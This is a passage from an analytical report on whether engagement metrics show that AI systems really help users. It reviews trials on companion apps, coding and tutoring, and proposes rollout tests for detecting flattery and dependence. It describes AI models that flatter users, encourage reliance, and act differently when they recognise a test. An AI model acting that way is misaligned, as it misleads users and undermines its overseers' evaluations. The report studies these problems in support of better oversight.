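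With about 78 people in each group, this trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It is therefore some evidence that three weeks of Replika has no large effect, good or bad, but it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials. On days 7 and 14, but not on day 21, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the games group. This might mean that the app encouraged people to seek out others or that it left a need unmet.

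Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued voluntarily. Of those who answered, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. This counts against the idea that companion apps are unusually habit-forming for everyone, but these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. In the student trial, those who had texted another person were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot group and then the journaling group. Continued use was therefore highest for the most beneficial activity in the student trial, but in the Replika trial it was higher for word games, which had no detectable social benefit.

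The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a more encouraging six-week study, in which college students given an AI companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without one. The review also mentions another study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. That figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. But if even some of those reports are accurate, an average wellbeing score could hide great benefits to a few people as easily as it hides harm.

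The table lists the trials that varied the assistant's behavior first, then those that assigned a companion or another activity, and then the surveys.

| Study | Participants and length | What the researchers randomized | Rating at the time | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, main trial | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none | Sycophantic version more helpful and understanding | Slightly lower social satisfaction than with the neutral version; no difference in time with others |
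| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 2,028 people, four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | Warm versions more engaging, by a shrinking margin | More attachment to warm versions; no effect of warmth on emotional or social health |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | Memory, questionnaire summary or neither | Changed mainly with repeated use | Some differences in seeking advice and sharing information |
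| De Freitas and colleagues (2024), week-long study | One week | Companion or control | Less loneliness after use | Relief continued through the week |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Less negative mood with the chatbot than with journaling | Only the human peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Replika or word games | No difference in perceived social benefit | No difference in loneliness or social health |
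| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 people, one year | Nothing | Not reported | More use preceded more isolation on one measure but not on another |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 people at follow-up, about one year | Nothing | Not reported | Small indirect association with lower wellbeing |
| *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* | Character.AI users, one survey | Nothing | Not reported | No later measurement |

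## When the metrics do track real help

In the trials that lasted for weeks, people's ratings of an assistant were a poor guide to their later wellbeing. But many requests have little to do with wellbeing. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula or a shorter cover letter usually knows what a good answer should achieve, so their reaction can be better evidence of whether the assistant helped than anyone else's.

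Users have information that outside judges lack. When a woman asks for a two-line reply to her landlord, she knows what they have already discussed and how easily he takes offense, while an expert tester reading the transcript has to guess. A thumbs-down usually means the response had a real fault, and OpenAI maintained this even after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. A company that overrules its users has to apply some other standard, which may reflect only its staff's tastes.

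People also tend to abandon tools that fail them. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of messages that Google developers sent to their coding assistant. Developers who later stopped using it tended to write more negative messages than those who continued. The correlation between tone and return was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

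Software work alone made up a large part of Anthropic's December sample, so a company that dismissed all its usage metrics could lose good evidence about much of its product.

### Five conditions

A small calculation shows when approval is informative. Suppose that an assistant succeeds in a share *p* of its conversations. Users press thumbs-up in a share *a* of the successful conversations and a share *b* of the failed ones. The approval rate is then

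*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

If the assistant gets better and users' habits stay the same, approval rises by the increase in *p* multiplied by (*a* − *b*). The metric therefore reflects the improvement only to the extent that users can tell success from failure.

With debugging, *a* might be 90% and *b* 20%, because users can see whether the program runs. If the success rate rises from 60% to 65%, approval rises by 3.5 points, from 62% to 65.5%. With advice on a business plan, *a* might be 80% and *b* 75%, because bad advice can sound as good as good advice. The same improvement then raises approval by only a quarter of a point. A 3.5-point rise in approval would require the success rate to go up by 70 points, which is impossible from 60%. If a company saw approval rise that much, *a* or *b* must have changed, perhaps because the assistant had become more flattering.

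Five conditions make a metric more trustworthy.

1. **The user can check the result.** This keeps *b* low. It also leaves less room for flattery, because praise won't make a broken program run.

2. **The rating comes after the result is known.** A cook can judge a recipe, but not before tasting the dish. In Sharma and colleagues' data, approval was low when users had acted on Claude's advice and said they regretted it.

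3. **The task has an end.** When it does, a company can count how many messages people needed to finish, and fewer is usually better. Bing's researchers could treat fewer queries per session as good news because a search is over once the person has found the page. A conversation about loneliness has no such point, so nobody can say whether 20 messages are too many.

4. **Leaving is easy.** A return visit is evidence of satisfaction only if a dissatisfied user would have gone elsewhere. An employee whose company pays for a single assistant may go back to it after any number of bad answers.

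5. **The company hasn't trained the model on the metric.** Training on approval can raise *b*, the share of failures that users approve of.

The first two conditions matter most for thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, the third for session length, and the fourth for return rates. The fifth matters for all these metrics. Metrics can meet these conditions to varying degrees. The evidence from coding shows that a metric can meet most of them and still mislead about one important question.

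### Programmers who felt faster

Coding should be the best case for usage metrics, since programmers can run the code. An early test, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), studied GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with their usage logs. The survey included statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity.

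Of all the usage measures, the acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that a programmer accepted) correlated best with that score. The correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity, even though it reflects what programmers thought after working with the code for a while.

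Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a piece of code can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. It is also possible that survival was a good measure of usefulness and perceived productivity was a poor one. The study can't settle this because it didn't measure actual productivity, which the researchers warn may differ from perceived productivity.

A company could raise a coding tool's acceptance rate without making the tool more helpful. Suppose a programmer sees four suggestions and accepts one, for a rate of 25%. If the tool splits every suggestion in half and shows the second half only after the programmer accepts the first, the programmer accepts two suggestions and rejects three. The rate rises to 40%, but the programmer ends up with the same code.

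Three years later, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured actual working time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

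The developers were experts who could test the code, and another developer usually reviewed it. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 when AI was allowed). But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. So a user who can check a result may still be unable to tell whether the assistant was worth using.

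Return visits would not have revealed the slowdown either, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study, after the study ended. They did so even though they had accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers kept using it only because they misjudged their speed, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. If that was why they continued, the high retention did reflect a real benefit, though a different one from the time savings they reported.

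The slowdown applied to experienced developers working on large, mature projects with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues report that in an older trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers with Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. One of METR's participants also says, in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he kept some tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI might have helped more with those tasks.

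That problem grew worse in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay may also have discouraged people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

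Refusing to work without a tool is a very strong form of retention. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected larger time savings than before, and that AI probably does speed them up more than it did in early 2025. But developers' expectations had been wrong in the first study, and their refusals removed much of the evidence on whether they were right this time.

Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to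 the project, the researcher would not have spent a week on it without AI, so AI has not saved that week.

### Estimating satisfaction from the next message

A programmer who gets working code may write "Thanks, that fixed the build error" in the next message instead of pressing a feedback button. Such messages often come after the user has tried the answer, so they are more likely than a quick thumbs-up to meet the second condition. Researchers now use language models to find these messages.

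Under the instructions in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), feedback counts as positive if the user confirms that the code or information was correct, worked or met their needs. Thanks count only if they clearly refer to the usefulness of the previous answer, so ordinary politeness doesn't inflate the score. Feedback is negative if the user corrects the assistant, says that the answer was wrong or confusing, or has to ask again because the answer failed.

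The method yields far more data than thumbs ratings do. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, but thumbs ratings in only 0.6%. Human readers agreed with the automatic labels for 85% of negative messages and 69% of positive ones. In the 32 turns that had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral message, the two tended to agree.

The method mostly finds dissatisfaction. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, perhaps because people have to complain to get a better answer but don't need to say thank you. A third of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no follow-up to read. Some of those users probably got what they needed at once. A company can use the method to find faults, but counting only expressions of thanks would underestimate how often its assistant succeeds.

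In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model rated users' satisfaction with coding help on a five-point scale, and manual reviews agreed with its ratings in over 87% of cases. This shows that the model can rate satisfaction much as a person would, but not that the code worked, because the reviewers relied partly on the same clues, such as thanks or complaints in the next message. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be happy with code that contains a subtle mistake, or annoyed by a correct answer that is hard to follow.

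Knowing that a user was dissatisfied may also not show what a better reply would have been. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' follow-up complaints to try to improve a model. This helped with short questions written for a test but not with longer, more complex ones.

A newer approach predicts satisfaction by each person's own standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and gives it a user's profile and a memory built from the user's other conversations. The judge first decides whether a reply meets that user's minimum standard. It then decides whether an acceptable reply is excellent, or how serious the fault is in an unacceptable one. Individual standards matter if satisfaction is to track real help, because two people can reasonably want different things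 from the same request.

A judge that accurately predicts satisfaction could also make sycophancy harder to see. If a user is satisfied only when the assistant agrees with him, an accurate judge will learn to score agreeable replies highly. And when people ask for personal advice, they often send follow-up messages and give thumbs ratings before they have acted on it.

### Better practice and worse exams

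Education allows a clean test of whether success at a task benefits the user, because students have to take exams without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or computers.

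The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others could use GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but was instructed to give hints without revealing the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer and common mistakes. The table shows estimated average scores out of 100, based on an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

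| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Both chatbots would have succeeded if the company's aim had been to help students finish their exercises, but neither helped them learn more than a textbook did.

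Students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Even if their satisfaction was an honest report of how the practice session went, it would still have been poor evidence of learning.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students most often just asked it for the answer, which it got right only about half the time when the researchers did the same. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam questions, as one would expect if they had copied the answers without following the reasoning.

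Students sent more messages to GPT Tutor and spent 13% more time with it than with GPT Base. GPT Base, the version that harmed learning, would therefore have looked better under OpenAI's rule that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The rule suits someone who only needs an answer, but a student still has work to do after getting one.

The practice scores would have led a launch team to choose correctly between the two chatbots, since GPT Tutor did better on both measures. They would have misled the team only about whether GPT Base was better than no chatbot, which an A/B test of two versions doesn't measure.

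The exam came straight after practice and covered similar problems at one school, so the experiment doesn't show how much students would have remembered months later. AI help can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with none. Learning gains and time spent didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of hints, so the study doesn't prove that ChatGPT's were better. In both experiments, the kind of help mattered, and students' progress with the exercises wasn't enough to show it.

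### Use and recovery in mental health programs

Digital mental health programs are a harder case, because people can't easily judge how their symptoms would have changed without the program. But researchers can compare use with scores on standard depression or anxiety questionnaires. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 25 studies and found that people who engaged more tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.24, the same as the one between acceptance rate and perceived productivity for Copilot.

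A review of smartphone apps for depression and anxiety, *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, found less consistent support. For activity within the app, such as completing tasks, 8 tests found a significant association with symptom change and 34 did not. For the number of days people used the app, 1 test found a significant association and 7 did not. These counts don't prove that there was no association, since a study with 50 participants would detect a true correlation of 0.24 only about 40% of the time. But a company couldn't assume from them that more days of use mean healthier users.

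The correlation that Gan and colleagues found also doesn't show what caused the improvement. People with more energy may complete more exercises and recover faster. Some may keep using a program because they already feel better. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* notes that dropping out can be a sign of successful treatment as well as lost interest. Measuring symptoms when people leave a program with a fixed number of lessons could distinguish the two.

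### Success, benefit and character

Saying that a metric "works" can mean three things. The most modest claim is that it tracks task success, or whether the assistant did what the user asked. A stronger claim is that it tracks benefit, so that users with higher scores are better off than they would otherwise have been. The third is that it tracks the assistant's character, including what it would do when a user is wrong and doesn't want to hear it.

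The evidence for the first claim is good where the conditions hold, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, even in the same settings. The developers in METR's first trial finished their tasks but took longer, and the students with GPT Base solved more exercises but learned less. Both groups could judge the work in front of them but misjudged how much the AI had helped them.

Task success is usually weak evidence of character, because a candid assistant and a flattering one may write the same formula. Debugging is a partial exception. If a programmer insists that an error is in the database when it is in the login page, an assistant that just agrees won't fix the problem, and the programmer will find out within minutes and give it a poor rating. Success at debugging is therefore some evidence that the assistant will contradict a programmer when it has to, but it doesn't show that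 the assistant will contradict someone about their marriage. A model could learn to be candid in debugging, where false agreement fails visibly, and still flatter users in conversations where nobody can check. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat two kinds of users differently when their feedback differed. Nobody has shown how readily commercial assistants do the same with different subjects, but good results in one subject can't rule it out.

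Helping users doesn't establish an assistant's good character either. A novelist may gain confidence from an assistant's undeserved praise, finish the book and be glad of it, while another may give up writing after an assistant's honest and accurate criticism. The flattering assistant did more good here, but a company that judged its assistant's honesty by these outcomes would be misled.

The table applies the conditions to five common uses. It assumes the company hasn't trained the model on the metric in question. If it has, every entry is less reliable.

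| Use | Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices | Return rate | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Good evidence of task success if users have run the code. Side-by-side choices are weaker because users may pick before testing either answer. | Fair evidence that users value the tool, but not that it saves them time. | Useful as messages per solved problem. The raw length may rise because users are stuck. |
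| Factual questions | Good for facts that users soon test, such as a shop's opening hours. Poor for a plausible error that they never check. | Fair for everyday facts, because mistakes come to light and rival sources are easy to reach. | Weak, since a correct answer and a convincing wrong one can both end the conversation quickly. |
| Feedback on one's own work | Poor, because users can't easily check the verdict and may hope for praise. Better if they rate after an editor or customer has responded. | Poor, because praise can also bring people back. | Poor, since users may be revising carefully or enjoying more compliments. |
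| Relationship advice | Very poor. The assistant hears one side, the result comes later, and flattering replies earned higher ratings in experiments. | Very poor, because users may blame the other person when the advice fails. | Very poor, because the conversation has no clear end. |
| Companionship | Fair evidence that people enjoyed the chat or felt heard, but poor evidence of later wellbeing. | Poor, because attachment can grow while enjoyment declines. | Very poor, because a companion can lengthen a chat by making it hard to say goodbye. |

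## Designing a limited rollout that can detect flattery and dependence

An ordinary A/B test can show that users prefer a new assistant without showing whether it helps them more or flatters them more. A company can learn more by adding measurements to the rollout, but it has to plan most of them before the rollout starts. OpenAI had not done this planning in April 2025. It had no sycophancy test, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

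### Step 1: Write down what would block the launch

The launch team should choose the behaviors and the limits before anyone sees results. Once a model has won its A/B test, people can easily explain away each warning sign, especially if the company wants growth. In October 2025, for example, Nick Turley sent OpenAI's employees a link to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by year-end.

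"Too sycophantic" is too vague to be a rule. A useful rule describes something that two people reading the same conversation would usually recognize, such as:

- The assistant praises a plan without mentioning a serious flaw in it.
- It abandons a correct answer because the user objects, although the user has given no new evidence.
- It confirms that someone is persecuting the user when nothing in the conversation supports this.
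- It presses the user to stay after they have said goodbye.
- It encourages the user to confide in it instead of in friends or family.

The team can hold the new model to a fixed limit or compare it with the old model. A comparison is easier to set, but it allows slow decline. If each version may flatter 5% more often than the last, six updates could raise the rate by 34% without breaking the rule. A fixed limit, such as "misses the flaw in at most 2% of flawed plans", prevents this, so it makes sense to use both.

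The team also has to decide what to do with an unclear result. It can launch unless the test shows harm, or it can launch only if the test rules out harm above a certain size. A small test will usually miss a rare harm, so under the first rule a company could pass almost any model by testing it on too few people.

### Step 2: Pair each usage metric with a guardrail

A guardrail metric is one the company isn't trying to improve but won't allow to get much worse. Each usage metric needs a guardrail that would get worse if the usage metric had risen for a bad reason.

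| Usage metric | Guardrail | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | Share of mistaken users whom the assistant corrects | Approval rises and corrections fall |
| Side-by-side win rate | Share of wins in which the winning reply endorsed a user's mistake | The new model wins mainly where users are wrong |
| Session length | Messages per finished task, and messages sent after a goodbye | Sessions grow but users finish no more tasks |
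| Return rate | Share of users who say days later that the earlier help worked | More people return, but fewer say they got help |
| Visits per user | Share of users who show signs of emotional reliance | Visits and reliance rise together |

A second satisfaction score would be a poor guardrail for the thumbs-up rate, because flattery can raise both. Users' preferences may also fail to show whether a useful protection is working. OpenAI developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, but in internal tests of everyday chats, it found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries. If a later update broke such a feature, the win rate might not change.

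Each added guardrail makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. The team can let a few guardrails block a launch and use the rest for monitoring. When a blocking guardrail fails narrowly, repeating the test on new users is better than arguing over whether the failure was due to chance.

### Step 3: Run both models on prompts where the user is wrong

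Before releasing the new model to users, the company can test it and the old model on the same prompts, each containing a mistake the testers know about. In one prompt, a user might leave rent out of a café's budget. In another, a user might describe a quarrel in which, by their own account, they broke a promise.

Each prompt also needs a matching version in which the user is right. Otherwise, a model that criticized everyone would get a perfect score. A candid model should change its verdict when the facts change, but not when the user merely sounds more hopeful.

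Matching the prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that the old model corrects the user in 440 of 500 cases and the new one in 420. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But suppose they answered the same prompts and gave different results on only 60 of them, with the old model correcting the user in 40 and the new one in 20. The difference is then

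(40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6 standard errors,

because the prompts that both models handled in the same way no longer add noise.

The company can write the prompts itself or replay real requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying employees' coding tasks to predict how often a new model would misbehave. On 50,319 matched tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehavior, compared with 66 for its predecessor. A company could replay requests for personal advice in the same way. The comparison is fair only for the next reply, because the user's later messages responded to the old model's replies.

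Another weakness of staged tests is that a model may recognize them. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 8.83% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that passes tests with written prompts could still flatter real users, so the company also has to look at real conversations.

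### Step 4: Classify real conversations while protecting privacy

During the rollout, a language model can label conversations from both groups for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Sycophancy occurs in individual replies, so the company can label a random sample of them. To measure reliance, it has to count the people whose use over time shows it.

Following the same people over time conflicts with privacy. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single transcripts. A single transcript can show that Claude wrote a message to someone's girlfriend, but not that the same person had asked for 40 such messages that month. Phang and colleagues could follow people over time because they linked conversations to internal user identifiers, but stored only the categories their classifiers produced.

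A company could go further by keeping only weekly totals for each person, deleting the identifiers when the test ends, and reporting no group smaller than, say, 50 people. Staff could then no longer go back and read a puzzling conversation, but the company could ask some users for permission to have staff read their chats.

The way a company combines message labels can also bias a comparison between models. Phang and colleagues warn that flagging a conversation when any one message activates a classifier makes false positives more likely in long conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, it will flag about 1% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 2% of those with 20. A model that lengthened conversations would then seem to increase reliance even if it didn't. Comparing the same number of messages from each conversation avoids this.

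### How many users the test needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The estimate is based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and OpenAI cautions that it may change materially as its methods improve.

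Suppose that a new model doubles the rate to 0.30%. The number of rare cases in a group varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. The strength of the evidence is therefore roughly

z = (new cases − old cases) / √(new cases + old cases),

and the usual threshold is again 1.96. The table shows what a company could expect if it had a perfect classifier.

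| Users in each group | Cases with old model | Cases with new model | z | Chance of passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 6 | 1.0 | about 17% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 30 | 2.2 | about 61% |
| 16,000 | 24 | 48 | 2.8 | about 80% |
| 100,000 | 150 | 300 | 7.1 | almost 100% |

With 2,000 users in each group, the company would probably miss a doubling in cases. If it found 3 cases in one group and 6 in the other, the true rate in the second group could plausibly be anywhere from half to eight times the rate in the first, so a finding of "no significant increase" would be almost no evidence of safety.

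The same change could look like a success on the usage dashboard. If the additional 0.15% of users had been average and now use the assistant ten times as much, they raise the average session length by

0.0015 × (10 − 1) = 1.35%.

A team that saw only this figure might conclude that the new model was slightly more engaging for everyone.

OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that its measurements of undesired replies in sensitive conversations during A/B tests have "wide error bars" because such replies are rare and the tests are fairly small. It continues measuring after launch to get more precise figures. A company that wants an answer before launch can expand the rollout in stages and add up the cases across stages, pausing if they exceed the limit from step 1.

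### What classifier errors do to the result

Classifier errors matter most when the behavior is rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose the classifier detects 80% of attached users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Among 10,000 users of the old model, it finds 12 of the 15 real cases and adds about 50 false ones, totaling 62. Among 10,000 users of the new model, it finds 24 of the 30 real cases and again adds about 50, totaling 74. The doubling now looks like a 19% increase, and z falls from 2.2 to 1.0. The company would need about 75,000 users in each group, instead of 16,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

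If the company knows the error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For the old model, this gives (0.62% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 0.15%. But the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company thought that rate was 0.4%, it would estimate that 0.28% of users were attached, nearly twice the real figure.

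Errors that differ between the two models are worse, because a larger test doesn't remove them. If the new model writes more warmly and the classifier mistakes warmth for attachment, the classifier's false-alarm rate might rise from 0.5% to 0.6%. That would add ten cases per 10,000 users, almost as many as the real doubling did. The company can check for this by having people label a sample of conversations from both models without telling them which model wrote each one. The sample should include conversations the classifier didn't flag, so that the labelers can find cases it missed.

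People's labels are imperfect too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Several people should therefore label each conversation, and the company should report how often they disagree.

### Step 5: Split the results by topic and amount of use

An overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of conversation. Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times obtained (Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* summarizes the Times report). If sycophancy rose from 10% to 15% of those conversations and stayed the same everywhere else, the overall rate would rise by only 0.75 percentage points.

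The company should also group people by how much they used the assistant before the rollout, and compare heavy users of the new model with heavy users of the old one. If it grouped them by use during the rollout, a new model that turned light users into heavy ones would change who was in each group. New accounts have no earlier use, so they need their own group.

Including more heavy users can make a small test much more powerful. Suppose all the attached users are among the heaviest tenth of users and make up 1.5% of that group. If the company tests 2,000 heavy users with each model, it can expect 30 cases with the old model and 60 with the new one, for a z of 3.2. A random sample of the same size would give a z of only 1.0. However, this design exposes more of the people most likely to be harmed to the new model, and it would miss attachment that developed among light users.

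### Step 6: Ask for a second rating days later

A few days after a conversation, the company can ask a random sample of users whether they acted on the assistant's advice, what happened, and how they would rate the advice now. The right delay depends on the request. A recipe may need one day, and advice about a job interview may need two weeks.

Asking the same people twice shows how their opinions change. Suppose the new model gets 80% approval at first and 66% a week later, while the old one goes from 77% to 74%. The new model is rated higher at first but lower after a week, when people have more information to judge by.

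Many people won't answer, and those who have abandoned the assistant may never see the question. If 600 of 1,000 people respond and 70% of them approve, the approval rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. The company should contact people outside the app where it has permission, and check whether response rates differ between the two models. It should also keep private details, such as whether someone has left their husband, out of the message, because another person could see the notification.

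A second rating is most useful for detecting advice that visibly failed. It will miss some false beliefs, since a person who still believes what the assistant told them has no reason to lower the rating. The classifiers and the matched prompts have to cover those cases.

### Step 7: Keep some users on the old model for months

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old model after everyone else has moved to the new one. It lets the company keep comparing the two after the launch, when people's first reactions have worn off.

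Those reactions can mislead in either direction. A novelty effect is a temporary rise in use or approval because something is new. People can also dislike a change at first and then get used to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the warm versions' lead on engagement shrank over four weeks. To look for a novelty effect, the company can plot the weekly difference between the groups after the change. If the difference is still shrinking when the test ends, the final figure is not yet a long-run estimate.

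Dependence may grow over months, particularly if the assistant remembers past conversations. AllSides (2024) quotes OpenAI's observation that remembering details about users creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". Memory also makes a short test harder to interpret, because the new model starts with notes from the old one. If the company later moves people back, the old model then has notes from the new one.

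To separate the effects, the company could assign people to four groups: the old model with and without memory, and the new model with and without memory. Kirk and colleagues randomized memory in this way, but only for four weeks. The company can also repeat the matched prompts from step 3 with an empty memory and with months of invented history to see whether the assistant becomes more agreeable as it learns about someone.

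A 1% holdout would be ample for ChatGPT. At a company with 200,000 users, it would include only 2,000 people, with about three expected cases of heightened attachment. That company might need to hold back 10% instead. It should count all users in the group they were first assigned to, so that a model doesn't look better because unhappy users have left.

The company also has to decide when to end the holdout. It should do so early if the old model proves more harmful, and it should give people in the holdout urgent safety fixes in the meantime. Ending the holdout can upset people who have grown attached to the old model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve at least several months to move between models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

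### Predicting long-run effects from early ones

Few companies will delay a launch for six months to wait for the results of a holdout. They can instead use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. Suppose that in past data, when the return rate after two weeks was 10 percentage points higher, the share of users who said after six months that the assistant had helped them was 5 points higher. If a new model raises the two-week return rate by 2 points, the company would predict a 1-point rise in that share after six months.

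This prediction assumes that the new model affects the later outcome only through the surrogate. If the model also gives worse advice, the return rate won't reflect that part of the effect. The prediction also assumes that no outside cause explains the pattern in the past data. For example, people with more free time might both return more often and get more out of the assistant, in which case raising the return rate wouldn't help anyone.

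Finally, the old relationship between the surrogate and the outcome must hold for the new model. Flattery is more likely to break this assumption than the others. If earlier models brought people back by being useful and the new one brings them back with praise, the same 2-point rise could wrongly predict a benefit. Training on the surrogate makes this more likely, as with the pointless goodbyes that earned hearts in Han and colleagues' experiment.

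Using several surrogates can help, especially if they include guardrails such as how often the assistant corrects mistaken users. The company can then check the predictions against its holdouts. If a surrogate predicted a benefit for each of the last ten launches but the holdouts showed a benefit for only five, the company should stop relying on it.

### Consent for experiments on wellbeing

People in an ordinary A/B test have usually accepted general terms of service and don't know which version they have. That may be acceptable when the company has good reason to think both versions are safe, but it is much harder to defend when the company suspects that one version makes people dependent and wants to find out.

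The OpenAI–MIT trial is a better template for such a study. An ethics review board approved it in advance, and the participants had volunteered. A company running a similar study should tell people that the versions differ in manner and that it will measure their wellbeing. It may have to withhold which version is more flattering until the end, because knowing would change the ratings. People should be able to leave at any time and return to the old model.

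Volunteers may differ from the people at greatest risk, so a study that relies on them can't replace monitoring during an ordinary rollout. The rollout includes only models that passed the matched prompts, and uses automated labels to watch for harm. The study asks about loneliness or contact with friends, and only adults who have agreed to answer receive its questionnaires.

The company must also decide beforehand what to do if it finds someone in danger. If it stores only anonymous totals, it can't help that person. OpenAI now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to self-harm. Such a system protects some people but reduces their privacy, and users should know about it before they start.

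### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI now carries out parts of this procedure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested for sycophancy both on fixed conversations and in early A/B tests. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

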